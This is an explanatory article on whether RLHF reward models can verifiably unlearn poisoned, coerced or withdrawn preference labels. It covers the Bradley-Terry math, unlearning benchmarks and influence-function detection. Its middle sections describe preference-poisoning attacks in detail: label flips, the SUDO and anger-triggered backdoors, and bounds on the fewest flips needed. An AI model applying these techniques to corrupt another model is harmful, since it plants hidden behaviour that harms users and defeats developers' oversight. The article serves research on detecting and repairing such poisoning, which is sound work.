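# Can reward models verifiably forget poisoned or retracted preference labels?

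## What would it mean for a reward model to forget a label?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on people's judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then use its scores to train a language model to write the kind of answers people preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the judgements may later need to be removed because an attacker inserted them, a rater gave them under pressure, or the person who gave them no longer wants the company to use them. Machine unlearning is the field that studies how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Most of its methods were developed for other kinds of model, and it is not obvious what successful removal would look like for preference judgements.

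### From judgements to scores to behaviour

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, and a preference label records one person's judgement of which answer is better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. That model then writes two answers to each prompt, human annotators choose between them, and developers train the reward model on the choices. Finally, developers train the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

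The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built theirs this way from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 15,000 labelled pairs.

A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the judgements. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

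P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. The loss for one label, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

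The loss for a label is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen answer's. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum of these losses over all the labels.

In this set-up, only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Comparing two reward models therefore means comparing their score gaps, not their raw scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if some set of scores can reproduce the preferences in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit recovers exactly the share of judgements that went each way. If no set of scores can do so, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit is the closest compromise,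 and a label on one pair then shifts the predictions for other pairs.

Real preferences fit the model imperfectly. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, lists some of the reasons: preferences change during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that a single score reduces to one. A reward model is thus a summary of recorded judgements, and its training does not distinguish honest records from false ones.

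In the last stage the policy trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: each answer keeps its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reward model scores one answer w points above another, the odds between them change by a factor of e^(w/β). With a small β, a modest error in the reward model becomes a large error in behaviour.

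*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which rewrites the preference loss as a function of the policy so that the policy trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Much recent work on bad preference labels uses DPO, so its results apply to reward models only by inference.

### Poisoned, coerced and withdrawn labels

A poisoned label is one that somebody inserts or alters to change how the model behaves. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that one ordinary user can change a language model for all its users through the upvote and downvote buttons. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes produce the harmful answer they want, since the model's output is partly random, and then rewards that answer with feedback. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model more likely to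 write insecure code.

Poisoning takes two forms, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats as separate attacks. In a label flip, the attacker reverses a real person's judgement of a real pair. In an injection, the attacker adds their own preference pairs, which no one ever honestly judged.

A coerced label is one that somebody made the rater enter. In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation into the people who rate Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced the article in full (Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). One worker's job was to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. When two raters disagreed, they held a consensus meeting, where the worker said the more domineering one "bullied the other into changing their answers". Google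 replied that ratings help it to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. The case shows how coerced labels come about, but it doesn't show that any were used to train a reward model.

People can also be pressured into labelling in the first place. Rest of World (2023), a technology news outlet, reported a student's complaint that a vocational school in Gansu, China, had forced more than 160 students to annotate data for the search company Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu said it was unaware of the situation. The work was general annotation, not preference labelling. A preference label obtained the same way might be accurate, but someone could still object to keeping it because of how the company got it.

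A withdrawn label is one whose author no longer agrees to its use, whether or not it was right. Anthropic's help page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that when users of its chatbot Claude turn off the use of their data for training, the company leaves their stored chats out of future training runs. The data stay in models already trained and in training that has already begun. Users' ratings of Claude's answers are the closest most people come to producing preference labels, and Anthropic keeps this feedback for five years under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Since this kind of withdrawal affects only future training, unlearning would have to remove the label's influence from existing models.

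### Retraining as the benchmark

Suppose a provider, the organisation that trained the model, has a list of labels to remove. These labels are the forget set, and the remaining training data are the retained set. The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one, called the retrained model, on the retained set only. Because the retrained model is trained without the forget set, it is the natural benchmark for any method that takes less compute.

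*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose result has the same distribution as a model retrained without the removed data. For any input, the spread of possible outputs is the same whether the provider unlearned or started again. The definition compares distributions rather than individual weights because training involves chance. The network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, and some other methods satisfy it by organising the original training so that only part of it needs repeating.

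Approximate unlearning does not require this equality. It uses less compute than retraining and aims to bring the trained model close to a retrained one. The evidence that the two are close may come from experiments alone or, in certified removal, from a proved bound on how well anyone could tell them apart. The definitions cover any model that maps inputs to outputs, including a reward model, which maps a prompt and an answer to a score.

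Not everyone who removes data wants the retrained model. Liu and colleagues, who wrote one of the rare papers that unlearn preference pairs directly from a reward model, considered retraining but rejected it, partly because of its cost. They also argued that a label with a bad effect on one prompt may have a good effect on others, so removing it everywhere could make the policy worse. They wanted better answers, and measured success by how often a judge preferred the new policy's output. That is a reasonable aim for a developer, but someone who had withdrawn a label would learn very little from such a result about whether the model had forgotten it.

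### Fourteen comparisons

A small example brings out how far apart the possible aims lie. Suppose a data set holds fourteen labels on one preference pair, a cautious answer and a reckless one. Eight honest labels favour the cautious answer and two honest labels favour the reckless one. Four poisoned labels also favour the reckless one. Let the reward model have a single weight w, the lead of the cautious answer over the reckless one, with no regularisation, that is, no penalty for large values. Its total loss is

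L(w) = −8 ln σ(w) − 6 ln σ(−w).

The slope of this curve is 14σ(w) − 8, which is zero when σ(w) = 8/14, so the fitted weight is w = ln(8/6) = 0.29. The implied preference for caution is 57 per cent, the same as the share of labels that favour it, as we would expect from the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues. The same calculation covers every way of dealing with the four poisoned labels, with a tie counted as half a vote for each answer.

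| Treatment of the four labels | Votes, cautious to reckless | Fitted weight | Implied preference for caution | Average loss on the four labels as first recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in place | 8 to 6 | ln(8/6) = 0.29 | 57% | 0.85 |
| Delete | 8 to 2 | ln(8/2) = 1.39 | 80% | 1.61 |
| Reverse | 12 to 2 | ln(12/2) = 1.79 | 86% | 1.95 |
| Score as ties | 10 to 4 | ln(10/4) = 0.92 | 71% | 1.25 |

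The differences grow once a policy trains on the scores. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.5, the best policy gives the reckless answer 36 per cent of the time under the poisoned reward model, 14 per cent with ties, 6 per cent after deletion and 3 per cent after reversal.

Each of the three repairs could be called "forgetting the poisoned labels". Which one is right depends on where the labels came from, and the fitted model does not record that. If the attacker injected the four labels through fake accounts, the vote without the attack would have been eight to two, and deletion restores that count. Reversal would add four cautious judgements that nobody made. If instead four real people chose the cautious answer and the attacker flipped their labels, the correct count is twelve to two. Deletion would then discard four genuine judgements and leave the reward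 model at 80 per cent, when training on the true labels would have brought it to 86.

The technical definition has a gap when labels have been flipped. The retrained model learns only from the retained set, so here it is at 80 per cent. A provider could carry out exact unlearning, the strictest standard in the field, without undoing the attack.

Withdrawal calls for deletion even when the label was honest and sensible, because reversing it would record the opposite of what the person thought. If a label was coerced and the rating system kept the answer the rater gave before the consensus meeting, the provider can reverse the label by restoring that answer. If the system kept only the final answer, or if the objection is that the rater worked under threat, deletion is the defensible choice. Scoring the four labels as ties doesn't remove them. It records each one as a statement of indifference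 and moves the result towards 50 per cent, which makes sense mainly when the provider cannot tell whether the labels are true or false.

Some evidence suggests that reversal works on ordinary errors. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on making better use of scarce human annotation, flipped the labels that contradicted the predictions of a model trained on the same data. These made up 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR, two public preference data sets. DPO policies trained on the flipped data beat the starting model in 55.7 and 60.2 per cent of comparisons respectively, a larger gain than the original labels gave. The paper compared flipping the suspect labels with leaving them alone, so it does not show whether deleting them would have worked as well. Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggest that reversal helps only when the errors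 are obvious. One setting of that method reversed between 27 and 85 per cent of flipped labels, more as the flips became more clear-cut, yet it estimated the underlying preferences no better than the alternative setting did.

Doubt about which labels are false makes reversal riskier than deletion. If the four suspect labels in the example were honest, the true figure is 57 per cent, which deletion overshoots by 23 points and reversal by 29. Such doubt is normal. *PLC-DPO* (2026) deliberately flipped 20 per cent of the labels in a data set and had its training procedure estimate the probability that each label had been flipped. The average estimate was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest. Counting each of the four poisoned labels as 0.47 of a vote for caution and 0.53 for recklessness would put the reward model at 71 per cent, in effect the tie row of the table. A cautious automatic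 correction can thus fall well short of both deletion and reversal.

### Why a high loss on the forget set misleads

The most natural check on forgetting, testing the model on the forget set again, is unreliable because a model can get those labels badly wrong without having forgotten them. In the last column of the table, the retrained model has an average loss of 1.61 on the four deleted labels. It still gives their verdict a probability of 20 per cent, because two honest people reached the same verdict. The model whose labels the provider reversed has a higher loss, 1.95, which could be mistaken for more thorough forgetting.

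Some unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the forget set. Liu and colleagues ran the reward model's training backwards on the labels they wanted to remove, so that each step made those labels less likely. In the fourteen-label example, every such step increases w. It rises from 0.29 past the retrained model's 1.39 and then the reversed model's 1.79, and keeps rising for as long as the updates continue. The loss also rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

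Accuracy is an even worse guide. The poisoned reward model already ranks caution ahead, by 57 to 43, so it disagrees with all four poisoned labels before any attempt to remove them. A provider could therefore truthfully report zero accuracy on the forget set without having changed the model.

With withdrawn labels, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose the data held only the ten honest labels, and one of the eight people who favoured caution withdrew. Retraining on the other nine labels lowers the model's preference for caution from 80 to 78 per cent and raises the loss on the withdrawn label from 0.22 to 0.25. The retrained model still predicts that person's label because seven others gave the same one. To force a high loss on it, the provider would have to train the model against those seven labels, which it may still use.

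Experiments on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show the same pattern at scale. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned each model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, chose 100 of them as the forget set, and trained a reference model on the other 900. The original models answered 95 to 100 per cent of the forget set correctly, and the reference models still answered 77 to 85 per cent correctly without having trained on it. Perfect unlearning here would therefore lower accuracy by some 14 to 21 points, and a drop much beyond that is damage.

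Khan and colleagues then produced 234 unlearned models with six methods at three learning rates. One method retrained the model on wrong answers to the forgotten questions. On the LLaVA model, it gave the lowest forget-set accuracy at every learning rate. At the highest rate, it also produced the model farthest from the reference model when the researchers counted errors on both forgotten and retained questions. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so applying this method to a reward model would mean reversing the label. Among the 170 models that kept at least 70 per cent accuracy on the retained questions, those with lower forget-set accuracy were generally closer to the reference. This relation reversed among the 64 models below 70 per cent.

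A model can reach the right forget-set accuracy without real unlearning. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) examined classifiers that had to forget a whole category of data. On this task, the retrained model scores 0 per cent on the forget set. A trivial round of fine-tuning also reached 0 per cent on all three data sets. It even outdid the retrained model on membership inference, a test based on guessing whether a given record was in the training data.

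Current practice increasingly compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. The main measure in *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) is the absolute gap between the two models' accuracy on the forget set, so an unlearned model can fail by being too accurate or not accurate enough. For a reward model, the equivalent would be the gap between the two models' predicted preferences on each pair in the forget set. A small gap is necessary, but it measures only outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that substantial information about the forget set can remain recoverable from a model's internal representations even when forget-set accuracy and simple membership tests both look good. Khan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of their 170 healthy models, 132 moved closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 moved farther from it in their internal activations.

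None of these experiments used a reward model, but the way developers build reward models gives reason to expect the same problem. The score comes from one thin layer on top of a large language model. A provider could in principle adjust that layer until the scores on the forget set matched those of a retrained model, while leaving in place whatever the network below had learned from the labels. Checking for this requires comparing the model's internals, as well as its scores, with those of a retrained model, which a provider that used unlearning to avoid retraining does not have.

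## How few bad labels can corrupt a reward model?

Published attacks have succeeded with as little as 0.3 per cent of a preference data set poisoned. The lowest figures come from attacks meant to change a model's behaviour on a narrow set of prompts, and changing its overall preferences takes more bad labels. Most experiments measured only the final policy, so they show that the poisoning affected the policy but not how much it changed the reward model.

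### The early attacks

Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor that made the policy comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a single rare word, SUDO. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* introduced a more constrained attack the same year, RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator could change only the ranking of existing answers. The annotator wanted the policy to write longer answers while otherwise behaving much as before. The false rankings taught the reward model to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning passed this bias on to the policy.

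*Best-of-Venom* (2024) instead injected preference pairs whose preferred answer mentioned an entity the attacker had chosen. The researchers trained a reward model based on Google's language model FLAN-T5 XL, using Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a data set with 349,000 training pairs from Reddit. They tested the reward model on its own with held-out clean and poisoned pairs. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also attacked the reward model directly, flipping labels to promote or demote a chosen outcome. *SAFER* (2025) reports that they had to flip only 0.3 per cent of labels, and cites another group that planted a backdoor through DPO with 0.5 per cent poisoned data. A broader test on 22 widely used models found that larger models were not always harder to poison.

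### A backdoor that anger switches on

A provider can search its data for a rare trigger word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead chose a trigger that ordinary users might produce without knowing it, a violent request made in an angry tone. They poisoned 1 or 10 per cent of the preference data from HH-RLHF and trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were harmful, and agreed with human judges on 98.5 per cent of a sample.

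With 1 per cent of labels poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7 per cent of violent requests with angry phrases that were not in its training data, and to 23.7 per cent of normal inputs. With 10 per cent poisoned, these rates rose to 85.6 and 28.1 per cent. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, the same increase in poisoning raised the rate on the angry requests from 42.2 to 77.5 per cent, while the rate on normal inputs stayed at about 14 per cent.

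The anger trigger explains only part of this. Dutta and colleagues also planted the SUDO backdoor in the same 8-billion-parameter model, again with 1 per cent poisoned. That model still answered 47.8 per cent of the angry, violent requests harmfully, although its poisoned labels had nothing to do with anger. On this comparison, the anger trigger accounts for about 24 percentage points at 1 per cent poisoning and 34 at 10 per cent.

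These policies learned through DPO, without a separate reward model. Dutta and colleagues repeated the attack with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the policy on a reward model's scores. On Google's Gemma-2B, the success rate on unseen angry phrases fell only from 61.7 per cent with DPO to 57.3 per cent with PPO when 1 per cent was poisoned, and from 76.0 to 69.2 per cent when 10 per cent was. So the backdoor also appears when training goes through a reward model. It isn't clear how much the reward model contributed, because the researchers tested only the policy's answers and also used poisoned data in the first fine-tuning stage.

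### Why the effects of flips add up

Experiments show what particular attacks achieved, but the best possible attack might need fewer labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses a simple property of the preference loss to derive a lower limit on the number of label flips needed.

Training adjusts the model's weights until the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, is zero. In the fourteen-label example, before an attacker flipped four labels, twelve would have favored the cautious answer and two the reckless one. Each label for caution contributes σ(w) − 1 to the slope, and flipping it changes that contribution to σ(w), an increase of exactly 1 whatever the value of w. Four flips therefore change the total slope from 14σ(w) − 12 to 14σ(w) − 8, and the fitted weight drops from 1.79 to 0.29.

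The general result has the same form. In a linear reward model, the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Write ψ(x, A) for the list of features of answer A to prompt x. If a person preferred A to B and an attacker flips the label, the gradient changes by

ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B).

This vector depends on the pair but not on the current weights. The paper proves the same for DPO when the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features apart from a normalising term. For DPO, the shift is β times as large. In both cases, the effect of a set of flips on the gradient is the sum of their separate effects, but their effects on the fitted weight do not simply add. In the example, the first flip lowers w by 0.49 and the fourth by 0.30.

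Suppose that the attacker wants training to stop at a particular set of weights. The flips must then cancel the gradient that the honest labels produce at that point, which the paper calls g†. Its set-up limits every feature vector to a length of 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. It follows that

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / 2β,

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. An attacker who wants the reward model in the example to be indifferent, with w = 0, faces a slope of 14 × 0.5 − 12 = −5. Each flip adds 1, so the attacker needs five, which makes the vote seven to seven.

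With twice as many labels in the same proportions, the attacker would need ten flips. This suggests that shifting a model's overall preferences takes a share of the labels, not a fixed number. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who inject preference pairs to enforce a target policy, and found that the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

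Backdoors seem to need far fewer poisoned labels, probably because few honest labels contradict them. If no honest prompt contains the trigger, a few poisoned labels determine the scores on prompts that do, however large the rest of the data set is.

The flips also have to shift the gradient in similar directions. If 100 flips cause shifts of equal length, all at right angles to each other, their combined shift is only as large as that of ten flips in the same direction. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses this to give conditions under which no attack with up to K flips can succeed. A data set that doesn't meet these conditions may still be safe from such attacks.

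The paper's experiments on real data were small. In one, the researchers took 50 SHP pairs and constructed a target policy that an attacker could reach by flipping seven labels, or 14 per cent of them. Both of their search methods found the right seven in under a second. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target.

Full neural reward models are harder to analyse. The shift in the gradient from a flipped label still has an exact formula, but it changes with the network's weights, so one can't add up the flips' effects in advance. The linear result applies exactly only if training adjusts the final layer and leaves the rest of the network frozen. A provider that knows which labels an attacker flipped can remove their effect from a linear model by calculating their exact contribution to the gradient, subtracting it and training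 until the model converges again, but in a full network the flipped labels have also shaped the features.

### Redundant data makes attacks cheaper

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few label flips could produce a given reward model. A linear reward model depends on its labels only through one total per feature. When there are many more preference pairs than features, many different sets of labels give the same totals and therefore the same reward model, so an attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips.

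The fourteen-label example has a single feature, so only the vote count matters. An attacker who flips five cautious labels and one reckless label changes the count from 12–2 to 8–6. Flipping four cautious labels gives the same count with two fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues' method takes an existing attack and looks for ways to get the same effect with fewer flips.

They examined the reward model itself only on synthetic data with fixed features. There, the attack could use fewer bad labels once the data held about five preference pairs per feature. With enough data, the reward models produced by the reduced and original attacks differed by only about a tenth of the change the original attack had caused.

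A more realistic test used RankPoison to flip 5 per cent of the labels, then trained three language models with DPO. On the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, the original attack made answers 55 to 163 per cent longer, depending on the model. The reduced version needed 20 to 30 per cent fewer flips, or 3.5 to 4 per cent of the labels, and still made answers 27 to 127 per cent longer. On the 73,907 pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF, another public data set, it needed 8 to 13 per cent fewer flips. It needed no fewer flips on a third data set, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features.

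These reductions in flips are modest, and on HH-RLHF the attack with fewer flips was also weaker. On the smallest model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the increase in length fell by half. The theory is also useful to defenders because it shows that, as long as the features are fixed, a reward model with richer features takes at least as many flips to attack. If training also adjusts the features, the attack could need far fewer flips in the worst case, though Kusaka and colleagues think this case is probably too pessimistic.

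Redundancy also makes repair harder. If different sets of flips can lead to the same reward model, no one can tell from the finished model alone which labels an attacker flipped. Identifying them requires the data or records of who supplied it.

### Can training resist bad labels?

If training could ignore bad labels, nobody would need to remove their effects afterwards. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested this idea on log-linear policies. Their defence ranks the pairs by how far a flip would shift the gradient and leaves out the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the provider expects. It does not try to identify which labels are bad. A second version adds a regularisation penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

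The researchers flipped 30 per cent of the labels on 160,000 SHP pairs as a severe stress test. They then measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and an ordinary DPO policy trained on the clean labels, where zero means no difference. K is zero in the column for clean labels.

| Training method | Clean labels | Random flips | Flips of the highest-ranked pairs | Flips towards a target policy |
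|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Leaving out the top K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularisation only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Leaving out the top K, with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the population of raters | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

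The correction for random errors, which used the true flip rate, removed three quarters of the damage from random flips. Against targeted flips, it made the damage nearly four times as bad as with no defence. WDPO came closest to the clean policy under the targeted attack, but it was almost as far away when the labels were clean, so its distance seems to depend little on what the attacker does.

Leaving out the top K pairs worked very well when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs. The ranking does not depend on which answer the label favours, so the defence discards the same pairs with or without an attack. In this case it removed every flipped label, and the remaining 0.018 comes from discarding good data. But the top K contained only 42 per cent of the pairs that the targeted attack flipped. The others stayed in training, and the result was slightly worse than with no defence.

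At lower rates of poisoning, the defence can do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the labels in samples of 6,000 pairs from three data sets. On a simpler version of the same measure, ordinary DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean policy, while the regularised defences ended up 0.023 to 0.039 away.

The provider also has to choose K in advance. The paper's guarantee limits the error in the gradient to the bias from discarding good data plus Kδ/(N − K), where N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest shift that a flip among the remaining pairs could cause. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels, but if K is too high, the provider discards good data. The researchers tried choosing K by comparing policies with the clean one, which a real provider would not have. Even so, only 15 of the 36 values they chose were at least as large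 as the true number of flips.

Existing defences do little against the anger backdoor. Dutta and colleagues tested six on Llama-3.2-1B with 10 per cent of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75.8 per cent of requests with unseen angry phrases. The best defence, which merges the model with another, lowered this to 53.2 per cent. The other five left it above 70 per cent.

Robust training can reduce the damage a provider has to repair later, but it does not replace unlearning. It limits the combined effect of an unknown set of bad labels. Someone who withdraws an honest label wants that one label's influence removed, and these methods don't single it out. The guarantees also cover only log-linear policies. A similar defence might work for a linear reward model, where flipping a label also causes a fixed shift, but a full neural reward model would need a different proof.

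### What a removal would have to undo

Random label flips cause general degradation. Suppose a large data set favours the cautious answer in twelve of every fourteen comparisons, and 30 per cent of its labels flip at random. The reward model's preference for caution falls from 86 to 64 per cent. The model still scores the cautious answer higher, but by a smaller gap, and the policy becomes less decisive. Removing the flipped labels' influence has to restore the gap, which the provider can check with trustworthy labels on ordinary prompts.

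A targeted bias, such as RankPoison's preference for long answers, also affects ordinary prompts. The attacker tries to leave everything else unchanged, so general accuracy may hardly change, and the provider has to measure the targeted property itself. Honest raters may like longer answers too, so a retrained model might keep some of that preference.

A backdoor is the hardest of these to check, because behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about it. The anger backdoor also worked with angry phrases on topics that did not appear in the poisoned data. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, it succeeded on 71.8 per cent of such requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the backdoor only for the phrases in the forget set could therefore leave most of it in place, and the provider would have to guess what kind of prompt triggers it to detect what remained.

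## Can the bad labels be found?

Almost every removal method starts from a forget set, so the provider first has to identify which labels belong in it. For a withdrawn label, the provider looks up what the person entered, which is easy if it kept a link between people and their labels. Attackers don't disclose which labels they poisoned, so the provider has to detect them. A coerced label may be accurate, and then the provider can identify it only from records of how it was collected, because nothing about the label or the trained model sets it apart.

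Routine accuracy tests may not show that anything is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved with 16 per cent of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33 per cent for the larger Gemma-2-2B, but accuracy did not fall in proportion. With half the labels swapped, the data held no information about preferences, and the scores increasingly followed answer length.

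### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without training the model again. To apply it to a reward model, Min and colleagues needed a validation set, a small collection of preference pairs with labels they trusted. The influence of a training label is

influence = −(gradient of the validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's own loss).

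H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. If a label's influence is positive, giving it more weight would raise the validation loss, so the label is harmful by that standard.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The label's gradient gives the direction and strength of its push on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights. Where many other labels constrain a weight, the loss curves steeply, so one label moves the weight very little. The validation gradient then converts the change in the weights into a change in the validation loss.

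In the fourteen-label example, the poisoned reward model has w = 0.29 and H = 14 × 0.571 × 0.429 = 3.43. A label for the reckless answer has a gradient of 0.571, so removing it should raise w by about 0.571/3.43 = 0.17. Retraining without it raises w by 0.18. For all four poisoned labels together, the formula predicts a rise of 0.67, but retraining gives 1.10. The estimate is good for one label but poor for a large group because the curvature H changes as labels are removed.

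The validation set determines which labels count as harmful. With one trusted validation label for caution, each reckless label has an influence of +0.07 and each cautious one −0.05. A validation label for recklessness would reverse both signs. More importantly, all six reckless labels get the same influence, although four are poisoned and two are honest. The formula cannot distinguish an attacker's label from an honest minority's label when both give the same answer to the same pair, and it would score a coerced label for caution as helpful.

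A variant called self-influence measures how strongly each label affects its own loss, so it needs no validation set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) tests it on data with 10 per cent of the labels deliberately corrupted, and reports that wrong labels tend to score high because the rest of the data do not support them. Honest minority labels also lack that support, so they may score high too. In the example, each reckless label has almost twice the self-influence of a cautious one.

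### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight being trained. Min and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains only small added matrices. This still left 42 million weights to train, so their Hessian would have had nearly two quadrillion entries.

They therefore used an approximation called DataInf. It treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, each built from one label's gradient. It then averages the inverses of these matrices instead of inverting their average. Each inverse has a short formula, so the calculation reduces to products between pairs of gradients.

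The gradients for 100,000 labels would fill 15.6 terabytes, so the researchers compressed them. They shuffled the entries of each gradient, gave each entry a random sign and added the entries up in 65,536 bins. This roughly preserves the dot products that DataInf needs and shrinks the gradients to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds. DataInf's worst-case error grows with the size of the model's layers, and its estimates can't be checked against the exact influences because nobody can compute those for a model this large.

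Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested how much the inverse Hessian matters in a smaller reward model, Llama-3.2-1B. When they left it out and ranked labels by gradients alone, the ranking did about as well as random choice at finding the most harmful labels, though it did better than the full formula at finding the most helpful ones. A provider that leaves out the inverse Hessian to save computation could therefore fail to find poisoned labels.

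### How many flipped labels the method found

Min and colleagues planted two kinds of bias in the 15,000 labels for their Llama-3-8B reward model. They flipped 6.56 per cent of labels towards the longer answer in one data set, and 4.17 per cent towards the more flattering answer in the other. They then ranked all the labels by influence, using a validation set in which the preferred answers were concise in the first case and free of flattery in the second.

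The usual measure of such a ranking is the area under the detection curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's error rates.

| | Bias towards length | Bias towards flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 984 | about 626 |
| AUC, influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
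| AUC, best of four simpler scores | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Labels flagged in order to catch 80% of the flips | about 5,500 | about 7,800 |
| Share of flagged labels that the researchers had flipped | 14% | 6% |

The influence function clearly beat the simpler scores, which used the reward model's confidence or compared its internal activations. It also caught more flips than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro did at the same rate of false alarms. But a forget set that included four fifths of the flattery flips would also include half of the data set.

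Some of the false alarms were probably real errors already in the data. To check, the researchers ranked the original HH-RLHF labels, without any planted flips, and had four people judge the 100 most suspect pairs without seeing the recorded labels. With the concise validation set, they found 47 wrong labels, 38 correct ones and 15 ties, while a random sample of 100 had 13 wrong labels. With the validation set for flattery, they found 55 wrong labels among the suspects and 33 in the random sample. The method is good at choosing labels for a person to review, but a provider that deleted everything it flagged would lose many correct labels.

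Detection also depends on knowing what to look for. In a search for length bias, a validation set that favoured long answers gave an AUC of 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the flipped labels now seemed helpful. Concise answers from a different data set, HelpSteer2, gave 0.620. Fifty well-chosen validation pairs were enough for nearly the full result. A provider that suspects a particular bias can realistically test for it, but to find a backdoor it would need examples of behaviour it may never have seen.

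Min and colleagues also reversed the most suspect labels and retrained the model. Reversing as many labels as they had flipped raised accuracy on the concise validation pairs from 49.9 to 59.4 per cent, slightly above the 58.5 per cent of a model trained on clean labels. Reversing 50 per cent more labels than that raised it to 64.1 per cent, but accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer fell from 44.9 to 38.1 per cent. On both kinds of pair combined, every version of the model, including the clean one, picked the preferred answer less than half the time. The gain on concise pairs therefore comes more from the model favouring shorter answers than from it getting better at identifying the preferred one.

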